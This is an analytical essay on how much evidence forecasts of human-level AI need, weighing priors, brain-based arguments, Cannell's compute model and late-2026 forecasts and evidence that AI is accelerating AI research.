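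The objection shows that nobody should trust a single prior to within a few percentage points, but the burden of proof still has rough limits even when people disagree about the reference class. Davidson's low and high estimates for AGI by 2100 are 5% and 35%. Reaching Karnofsky's two-thirds probability takes 5.2 bits of evidence from the low estimate and 1.9 from the high one. These limits also depend on Davidson's intuitions, but a sceptic who thinks the burden is 15 or 20 bits should be able to name the past cases that justify that figure.

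### What makes a claim extraordinary

Pigliucci and Boudry accept the astronomer Carl Sagan's saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but add that the saying needs criteria for which claims are extraordinary and how much evidence is enough. The evidence a claim needs can be measured in bits. A claim with a prior of 1 in a million needs about 20 bits to reach even odds, and one with a prior of 1 in 5 needs 2. However, people who disagree about the prior will also disagree about how many bits are needed.

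The science writer Michael Shermer calls a claim extraordinary if it conflicts with what almost everyone else accepts. For AI forecasts, it is unclear who "everyone" should be. As Karnofsky reads one survey, AI researchers gave human-level AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and a 70% chance by 2100, so a forecast that it will arrive this century would seem ordinary to them. But researchers who answered a slightly different question gave much later dates.

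Pigliucci and Boudry would base the prior on what the relevant experts agree on. Astronomers, for example, largely agree about alien visits. This approach doesn't work well for timelines. Karnofsky says in *AI Timelines* that no established field studies when transformative AI will arrive. AI researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but their job is to build AI systems. He compares relying on them alone to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

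Some sceptics think they should wait for hundreds or thousands of experts to examine the question and reach a consensus. Karnofsky shares their worry that the people discussing it are few and too similar. But he fears AI could arrive before such a field of experts develops, and he thinks critics are more likely to look for flaws once the idea is better known. He also argues that anyone who ignores every claim without expert backing can never be among the first to notice an important problem.

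These are reasons to investigate, and perhaps to take modest precautions. They lower the standard for acting without making transformative AI more probable. They would also apply to the claims of many other people who have believed that their cause would decide the future, and Karnofsky admits that most of those people must have been wrong. He tells readers to ask whether the claim about AI has better arguments or more trustworthy people behind it than the others did.

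### Refusing to give a probability

Others hold that nobody can justify any probability here. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's method, said it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone give it a probability, and called the method "useless". Davidson agrees that research isn't really a series of identical trials. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, these gave yearly probabilities within about a factor of two of the simple model's. This gives the formula some support, but it doesn't show that 1 in 300 was the right starting probability.

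Past forecasts do little to settle the matter. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that forecasts of ten years or more were often too vague to grade and seldom included probabilities, so we can't say how far to trust even a careful probability for 2060. Yudkowsky goes further and distrusts any claim to predict the distant future from the start.

People who refuse to give probabilities must also give up some sceptical claims. They can say that nobody has convinced them, but they can't say that human-level AI is unlikely this century or that forecasting it is extraordinary. They still have to make decisions, and someone who weighs the costs and turns down the billion-dollar precaution described earlier is acting as if the chance of human-level AI within ten years were below 2%, even if they won't say so.

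## Arguments from the brain

Davidson's priors leave out the human brain, the one system that certainly has human-level intelligence. People on both sides of the debate appeal to it. Some think the brain is so far ahead of any computer that AI will take a very long time to match it. Others reply that the brain is a physical object and that evolution produced it without understanding anything, so engineers with enough computing power should be able to build something as capable.

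### Why the brain looks out of reach

Neuroscientists have tried for nearly two centuries to link behaviour to brain measurements and have found few reliable links. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, argues that this is the norm, and that explaining behaviour in terms of brain measurements may be too complex for anyone to do. If so, engineers can't expect to build a mind by studying a brain and copying its design.

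Neurons also do more than the units in an artificial network. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They needed networks of five to eight layers to do it well. Kirkpatrick (2025) claims in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* that mathematicians deliberately defined computation more narrowly than thought, and that machines will need a new kind of computing to replicate humans.

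Brains also use energy and data efficiently. According to *Introduction to ‘Cognitive artificial intelligence’* (2023), people typically learn a new concept from as few as one example, while the dominant machine learning methods need a great many. Even insects learn quickly. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro describes an experiment on bumblebees, whose brains have about a million neurons. The bees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugary reward. On their turn, they rolled a ball closer to the target instead of the one they had seen move.

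A sceptic can add that evolution needed a vast number of generations to produce the brain. Engineers don't know how to reproduce most of it, the sceptic argues, so human-level AI must be a long way off.

### A claimed proof that AI can't learn to think like us

According to van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, no method can learn human-like thinking from data in a feasible amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. The goal is a program of limited size that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would:

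probability of a human-like choice ≥ share of possible behaviours that are human-like + a small margin

The proof that Ingenia can't do this quickly has four steps:

1. Start with a puzzle that computer scientists already consider intractable. The solver sees strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some small program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which.
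2. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it the strings and labels as if they were situations and behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new strings. If it does better than guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is none.
4. This would solve the intractable puzzle quickly, so Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

"Intractable" here means the time or data required becomes astronomical as the situations get more complex. Van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind.

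Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step, which replaces human behaviour with arbitrary strings. Human behaviour is highly structured; people's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn such patterns and still fail on strings that a cryptographic program had scrambled. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew. The same reasoning would "prove" that computers can't learn to recognise photographs, or even to tell dark images from bright ones.

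Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Someone could still try to repair the proof, but they would need to define human behaviour mathematically and account for the built-in assumptions of real learning methods, which may happen to suit the task.

Guerzhoy's reply is convincing, and there is also practical evidence against the claim. Language models predict the next word in human writing much better than chance, although Ingenia was supposed to be unable to do even slightly better than chance. This doesn't strictly refute the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations grow more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that AI systems that seem human-like turn out not to be when researchers test them rigorously.

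Even a correct proof might not affect timelines much, because a machine can do people's work without behaving like a person. Chess programs, for example, play better than people and in a different style. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* makes a related complaint that AI researchers have a history of mistaking their machines for theories of the mind, or for minds. That may be a serious problem for psychology, but a machine could do most people's jobs even if it taught us nothing about the mind.

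### Birds and aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. He imagines a debate in the late 1800s about flying machines. An optimist says that birds use wings to paddle through the air, so winged machines should be able to fly once engines are light and powerful enough. A sceptic answers that birds flap their wings while the machines use propellers, that tiny movements of air between the feathers may matter, and that nobody knows how birds soar or steer. These doubts were reasonable, but people built aeroplanes without copying most of what birds do.

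Kokotajlo guessed that flight became possible when engines could produce about as much power for their weight as bird muscle. He looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that it was close to this level. An assistant collected figures for other engines, which showed that engines had improved steadily and that the first flights came around the time they caught up with birds. Kokotajlo concludes that the Wrights' insights and experiments helped determine who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened.

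For AI, he thinks the equivalents of engine power are the size of a network and the length of its training. His milestone is a network as large as the human brain that trains for as long as a human lifetime, much like the lifetime anchor in Cotra's biological anchors report. If that isn't enough, developers can make the network ten times larger, train it for ten times as long, and try again. He argues that a working design is easier to find when it doesn't have to be efficient. He isn't claiming that a bad design will work if it is big enough, since Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed with any engine.

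Evolution would have had good reasons to make the brain complicated even if a simple design could do the same job:

- A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make both movement and birth more difficult, so evolution favoured clever ways to do more with less.
- A longer childhood would give an animal more time to learn, but also more time to get eaten. Instincts are safer.
- Evolution tries out millions of individuals in any case, so small refinements cost it almost nothing extra.
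- An animal without instincts might be very capable but have no interest in reproducing. Much of the brain's complexity may be there to control what animals want.

Suppose, for illustration, that a brain as complex as ours was 95% likely if human-level AI is easy to build and 100% likely if it is hard. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, so by Bayes' rule a reader who gave human-level AI a 20% chance this century should lower that estimate only to about 19%. A brain simple enough for anyone to understand would have been strong evidence that AI is easy, but nobody should have expected evolution to produce one.

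### Where the comparison with flight may fail

Flight is a single example, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence for his milestone. He would like to see a study of other cases in which people tried to build something that already existed in nature. Such a study might show that flight was unusually easy. For instance, nobody has built a machine that gathers raw materials and makes complete copies of itself, although bacteria do this.

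An aeroplane also does only part of what a bird does. It can't land on a branch, find its own fuel or heal a broken wing, but it doesn't need to do these things to carry passengers. Human-level AI has to do nearly all the mental work people do, so it may need more of the brain's properties than an aeroplane needs of a bird's. Kokotajlo was writing about transformative AI, and his comparison works better there because very powerful research tools might be transformative even if they lack many human abilities.

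The choice of measures is another weakness. We know in hindsight that engine power mattered for flight, but Kokotajlo admits that he hasn't argued that size and training time play the same role for AI. Yudkowsky's objection to the biological anchors, that brains and computers may use computation very differently, applies here too.

These objections weaken the case for his milestone, but they don't make the brain's complexity better evidence for long timelines. The evolutionary explanation for that complexity doesn't depend on the aeroplane example.

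### What a better sceptical argument needs

Kokotajlo doesn't dismiss every argument from the brain. He thinks a sceptic who points to something that brains have and AI lacks must also argue that transformative AI probably needs it, and that developers won't work out how to provide it soon after they reach his milestone.

Energy efficiency fails the first requirement. Aeroplanes use far more energy than birds and are still useful. In 2022 Cannell estimated that the hardware for one human-equivalent AI would draw about a kilowatt, at least fifty times the brain's 20 watts. But the electricity would cost only about $1,000 a year, much less than a salary.

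The complexity of neurons probably fails the second requirement, because extra compute can make up for it. If each neuron does a thousand times as much as forecasters assume, matching the brain takes a thousand times as much compute. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6 times a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes five to six years. Kirkpatrick could reply that extra compute won't help if brains do something computers can't do at all. Kirkpatrick's example is mathematicians proving theorems that lie outside the logic of computers. The usual answer is that a programmer can give a computer the same stronger assumptions the mathematicians use.

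Data efficiency is a more serious problem. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments rest on the claim that language models can't learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. Kokotajlo describes an argument he would find persuasive, which begins with the claim that transformative AI will have to do things like run companies and design new chips, where there is little data and mistakes are expensive. An AI that learned slowly would make too many mistakes, or the world would change before it had learned the job. Larger networks learn from fewer examples, but the trend suggests that networks a few orders of magnitude larger would still be less data-efficient than people. Researchers have worked on this problem for decades without solving it, so they may need decades more.

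He called this a good argument but wasn't convinced. He had not checked its claims, and some of them seemed false to him. He also suspected that in 1895 someone could have argued just as plausibly that flight would have to wait for energy efficiency or better steering. Aeroplanes turned out not to need energy efficiency, and better steering was easier to achieve than it looked.

The size of the gap also depends on what we count as data. Cannell estimates that by the age of 30, a person has taken in about 3 billion words, including their own internal monologue. That is about 6 billion tokens (the pieces of text that language models work with), compared with about 500 billion for GPT-3. But if we count everything a person sees and hears, which Cannell puts at about 10¹⁶ bits, the person has taken in 2,000 times as much data as GPT-3. Much of this information is repetitive, so neither comparison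 shows exactly how much less efficient AI is.

Sceptics can make a similar argument about learning on the job. According to *Beyond the Imitation Game*, current systems learn once and then stop, and general intelligence probably requires a system to keep exploring and adapting. This claim is more useful than a list of differences between brains and computers, because it gives a reason to think AI needs the missing ability. To support long timelines, a sceptic would also have to argue that developers will take many years to find a way to provide it.

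### The existence argument

The human brain is a network of cells that learns by changing the connections between them. It obeys the laws of physics and produces human intelligence, so at least one physical learning network can reach human level. Many sceptics accept some form of this existence argument. Van Rooij and colleagues, for example, assume for the sake of their proof that thinking is a kind of computation. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle, and they distinguish this kind of possibility from what engineers can do in practice.

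Guerzhoy uses the argument to answer people who think that producing human-level language is intractable for any physical process. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that talk. If the task is intractable, then either a widely believed assumption in computer science is false or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth.

The second possibility is hard to rule out. Even if intelligent life almost never evolves, anyone who wonders about it must live on one of the rare planets where it did. Our existence is therefore weak evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Other clever animals are better evidence. Ravens use tools and plan ahead, and we could be asking the question even if they had never evolved. Raven-level intelligence probably didn't take extraordinary luck to evolve, although the step from there to human intelligence might have been harder.

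The existence argument doesn't give a date. It was just as sound in 1950, when nobody could have built human-level AI. Davidson's calculation shows how little it changes a forecast. He left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible and got a probability of 8.1% by 2036. If the existence argument removes that possibility completely, the result is:

8.1% ÷ 0.9 = 9%

### Cannell's model and the brain's compute

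Cannell, who had argued in 2015 that the brain is a general-purpose learning system, used the brain to predict a date in 2022. In his model, the abilities of the best brains and artificial networks depend mainly on the total compute they use to learn:

training compute = operations per step × number of steps

He defined an animal's training compute as the number of operations its brain performs while the animal grows up. He compared eight brains or parts of brains with nine AI systems and found that those with more training compute were generally more capable. The table gives some of his estimates.

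| Brain or AI system | Operations | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | Controls a flying body and finds food |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Recognises images |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ | Plays Go at professional level |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | Hunts and plays |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | Uses tools and plans |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | Does many language tasks |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ | Understand and produce language |
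| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ | General intelligence |

Cannell extrapolated the growth in compute and expected AI to become roughly as capable as people between 2026 and 2032. Allowing for setbacks, such as a sudden end to improvements in chips, he put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75%. He thought developers might still need new algorithms, but that ideas were easier to come by than the hardware to test them.

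He also argued that the human brain has no secret ingredient, because it has the same main parts as the brains of other mammals and our ancestors had too little time to evolve a fundamentally new design. In his view, we differ from other apes because our brains are larger and learn for longer, and because language lets each generation learn from earlier ones.

A common objection is that operations in a brain and in a computer aren't comparable. Cannell estimated that a human brain's connections carry about 10¹⁴ signals a second. He multiplied this by 100 because artificial networks usually do calculations for every connection, including those that carry no signal. Both this factor and any allowance for the complexity of neurons are matters of judgement.

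Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy shows how uncertain such estimates are. His main range for the compute needed to match the brain's abilities was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He warned that the right software might still be very hard to create. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so his main range implies 10²² to 10²⁶ operations for a human upbringing, a range that includes Cannell's 10²⁵.

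This uncertainty matters less now than it did in 2022. If the largest training runs have grown by a factor of 3.6 a year since GPT-3, they passed 10²⁵ operations in about 2023 and 10²⁶ in about 2025. Human-level AI did not arrive at either point. Cannell wrote in 2022 that matching the brain's compute only makes AGI possible, and that the probability of AGI keeps rising as developers exceed that level. Still, the delay is some evidence that compute isn't the only thing missing.

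The ranking of abilities is also imprecise. No single test covers bees, Go programs and language models, so Cannell relied on his own impressions and on what he thought most people would say. AlexNet used five times as much compute as a honey bee and could only label pictures. Cannell's model is meant for flexible and efficient networks. This lets him explain such cases but makes the model harder to refute.

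### What the arguments do to the burden of proof

Some of these arguments only answer a reason for expecting a long wait. Others give a reason to expect a short one.

| Argument | Does it remove a reason for long timelines? | Does it supply a reason for short ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution makes complex brains anyway | Yes, the brain's complexity and mystery | No |
| Flight came soon after engines matched birds | Only as an illustration | Weakly |
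| The brain exists | Yes, the idea that human-level AI is impossible | Hardly at all |
| Guerzhoy's reply to the intractability proof | Yes, the claim that learning is provably infeasible | No |
| Ability follows training compute | Partly, the idea that the brain has a secret ingredient | Yes, if compute is the main obstacle |

A reader who stops treating the brain's complexity as evidence should return to the probability they held before counting it, which might be Davidson's 8% by 2036. Kokotajlo's reply removes the sceptic's reason for a lower estimate, but a much higher one needs other evidence.

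Cannell's model is the only one of these arguments that could raise the probability a lot. Going from 8% to 75% takes about 5 bits of evidence, and slightly more for his earlier deadline of 2032. His comparison of brains and AI systems probably can't provide that much. A sceptic who thinks AI lacks some essential ability would also expect systems with more compute to do better, so that pattern doesn't favour either side. Cannell and the sceptic disagree about whether AI will reach human level at around the brain's compute or only after some further discovery. Davidson's prior already includes some evidence from the growth of compute, which a reader shouldn't count again.

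Data efficiency and learning on the job could still be reasons to expect long timelines, because none of these arguments shows that AI can do without them or will soon have them. A sceptic who relies on them has to defend specific claims that researchers can test.

Gilestro thinks the burden of proof has already shifted on a related question, whether language models are intelligent. He argues that anyone who flatly denies that they are now owes a positive argument, though he calls this the most contested of his claims. He asks such sceptics to name a practical test in advance, and to accept the same test as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. This is a fair demand, but it doesn't address when human-level AI will arrive. A sceptic could agree that language models are intelligent and still expect them to need decades to learn new jobs as quickly as people do.

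## What each side has to show at the end of 2026

In 2016 a writer needed 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Helen Toner (2025) used this example in her essay *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. She thought people should find it jarring that even sceptics now expected human-level AI in the 2030s or soon after.

The burden of proof has also shifted. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 now counts as a sceptic and has to give reasons. One reader of Toner's essay objected that opinion had changed mainly among people in technology. The reader recalled that two months earlier, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs. They laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader conceded that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but said people in technology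 might not realise how much there is to physics.

### Where forecasts stand

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the definitions behind several forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms top-10% experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered about 80% likely, so the experts' date implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

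In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was October 2032 for a question that requires one system to pass a long conversation test, assemble a model car, and do well on exams and programming problems. A system could conceivably pass without being able to do most jobs, and one that couldn't assemble the car would fail even if it could do nearly all office work.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts fastest. Its main milestone used to be the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's August forecast was only slightly earlier. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher"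 would probably arrive in 2027. With such an AI, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also moved his forecast for AGI earlier. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 that it was two to three years away. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

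| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that outperforms top-10% experts in 90% of non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Erdil, as reported by Forethought | AI that fully automates remote work | Median 2045 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Metaculus | One system that passes four kinds of test | Median October 2032 |
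| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Some of this spread comes from differing definitions, because an AI could replace AI researchers before it could replace lawyers. But the first and last rows describe fairly similar systems, so their forecasters disagree about more than definitions. The panel also answered before the release of the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast.

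The State of AI Report's newest prediction is "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know how to grade the prediction a year from now.

### What people with long timelines have to explain

Anyone who expects a wait of several decades has to explain why AI keeps mastering tests that were meant to stay difficult. FrontierMath, for example, went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in less than two years. METR's 80% time horizon has grown from a few seconds in early 2020 to more than three hours.

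A common explanation is that these tests favour work that a computer can check. Developers can train a model on millions of such problems because a program can mark the answers, which it can't do for a business strategy or a choice of research topic. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports this. It estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's time horizon when the results are easy to check, against an earlier expectation of about four times. It puts the horizon for typical tasks inside AI companies at a half to a third of METR's, which makes the gap between easily checked work and ordinary work a factor of 40 to 60.

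Like a sceptic whose argument is based on the brain, anyone who relies on this explanation has to say in advance which abilities will lag and why developers won't soon supply them.

### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

The most important new evidence for short timelines is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks.

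METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The result depends on which models and methods the estimate includes.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
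| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall range | 1.3 to 3 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers that number very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, that it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said AI let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

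Outsiders can't properly check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR's judgement deserves more weight than Anthropic's because METR accepts no payment for its work, but readers still have to defer to METR.

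Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which the company meets when it observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. In August, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure.

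METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not yet done so. METR calculated that the unredacted August report implied a factor of 1.97. The August statement is therefore no longer good evidence against a doubling, and the November statement rests partly on forecasts that outsiders cannot examine.

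### Why a doubling would matter

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would mean that AI speeds up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Progress depends on both training compute and better algorithms, and AI mainly speeds up the algorithmic improvements. At the rates Alexander used for the biological anchors report (3.6 times a year for compute and 3 times for algorithms), two years of combined growth is a factor of about 115. To reach that in one year while compute still grows 3.6 times, algorithms have to improve about 32 times, which is a little over three years of progress at the old rate.

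Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays the same, tripling the pace of research takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times at the start, and she raises it to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to what Anthropic's employees reported, though she stresses that the figure is very uncertain. She writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

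People with short timelines still have to show that AI's speedup of AI research will compound. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of the next one. Toby Ord doubts that this will produce an intelligence explosion. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises his argument that AI is taking over coding and simple experiments first, while progress may be limited by choosing experiments and inventing new architectures. Even AI with the full range of research skills might run short of compute.

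Cotra's formula makes the substantial assumption that extra labour can make up for scarce compute without limit. If an idea can't be tested without a large training run, ten times as many researchers will mostly mean more people waiting for compute. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

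### How much the November forecasts put at risk

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. If METR's estimate is right, someone who had given it a 20% chance would now be more than 2.3 bits ahead of that version on a logarithmic score. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks they could have anticipated this, because AI companies had been saying for some time that their research was speeding up.

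The new forecast draws on several simple extrapolations, which mostly put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data about Anthropic, including its employees' estimates of their own productivity. If those data are misleading, several of the extrapolations will be wrong.

The forecast has the merit of a deadline. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive by the end of 2027. If such AI doesn't arrive by then, the forecast will score between 0.5 and 1.4 bits worse than a 5% forecast, depending on which probability in the range is used. If it does arrive, the forecast will score between 2.8 and 3.7 bits better.

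The forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though they are calling for a pause themselves. The assumption is reasonable, but it could make the forecast impossible to score. They should say in advance how large a slowdown would void the forecast. Otherwise, they could blame a miss on a two-week pause in one company's training.

### From benchmarks to ordinary work

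Benchmark gains also have to carry over to work that nobody designed as a test. Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that so far they mostly haven't. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

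Some of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold, not far from Redwood's estimate.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with task length. If 15% of requests failed because the instructions were unclear or a tool broke, the AI would have to complete 94% of the rest (0.80 ÷ 0.85) to succeed 80% of the time overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such problems and still got only 16 minutes.

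Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon for ordinary work doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark level in 20 months. But he finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, but if the pattern continues through 2027, forecasts based on METR's horizons will need much later dates.

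His figures and METR's can both be right. An AI that often fails can still help researchers a great deal, as long as they notice the failures quickly. An AI that replaces the researchers has to detect its own failures, so the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on reliability in a way that the doubling at Anthropic doesn't.

### Effects outside the AI companies

Cotra suspects that much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AGI. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, she suggests that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but think it will change the physical world slowly. She proposes measuring that change by counting how many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics make in one calendar year. Some people expect centuries of progress within months of full automation, while others expect research to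 speed up only modestly.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, defend the slow view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the pace at which people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also distrust exams as a measure of professional skill, because lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

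Rapid adoption would contradict this argument, but high benchmark scores don't. The growth in AI companies' revenue is hard to reconcile with very slow adoption. But spending more on AI doesn't necessarily mean getting more done, and the effect on GDP and employment has been small.

The missing economic effects don't count much against short timelines either. On Cotra's fast view, AI improves itself for months before physical technology changes noticeably, so both sides would expect little change in economic statistics in 2026. But people who hold that view can't use future growth as evidence for it. Until the growth happens, they have to rely on evidence from inside AI companies, much of which is secret.

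### LeCun and Marcus on what AI lacks

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. They learn to predict text, but text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. A four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model has read, and has used it to learn how objects move and what actions cause. LeCun wants AI to learn a model of how the world works and use it to plan. His view would lose support if language models became good at unfamiliar physical tasks without a new design.

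Short-timeline forecasters can answer that AI research takes place mostly on computers, and that if language models can automate it, they might invent the missing design themselves. LeCun could reply that research also requires planning and a grasp of causes. The two sides disagree about whether an AI could do a whole research project without the abilities he thinks it lacks, and companies could test this.

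Gary Marcus has argued since at least 2001 that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training examples, and he wants developers to combine them with systems that follow explicit rules. Original mathematical proofs by AI are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of his claim. They are consistent with a weaker version, because a computer can check formal proofs and discard the invalid ones, whereas most jobs offer no such check.

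Some optimists accept part of this list. In April, Hassabis named learning from experience, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, but he still shortened his timeline in October. He and the sceptics agree on much of what is missing but disagree about how long it will take to develop, and listing weaknesses can't settle that disagreement.

### Does the evidence count?

In January 2026 a participant on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the case for short timelines contains almost no evidence of the kind policy needs, meaning good studies that other researchers have examined and repeated. In the critic's view, much of the case consists of stories such as *AI 2027* and models built for the occasion. City councillors can use such a model to justify or condemn a railway by adjusting the assumed passenger numbers. The critic also complained that people use evidence about one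 thing to support claims about another, as when they treat METR's coding tasks as evidence about all mental work.

Another participant agreed that advocates of short timelines had often put too much trust in their methods, but denied that they had a special burden of proof. Unless a formal rule assigns the burden, as one may in a court or an agency, people should choose whatever seems best on all the available information. Keeping things as they are is also a choice, and it isn't evidence-based merely because it involves no action.

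The critic answered that the real alternative to spending money on AI is spending it on something with proven benefits, such as global health. The other participant compared this to choosing between two stocks. One will very likely return 1–2% and the other 0–10%, and the more predictable stock isn't necessarily the better investment.

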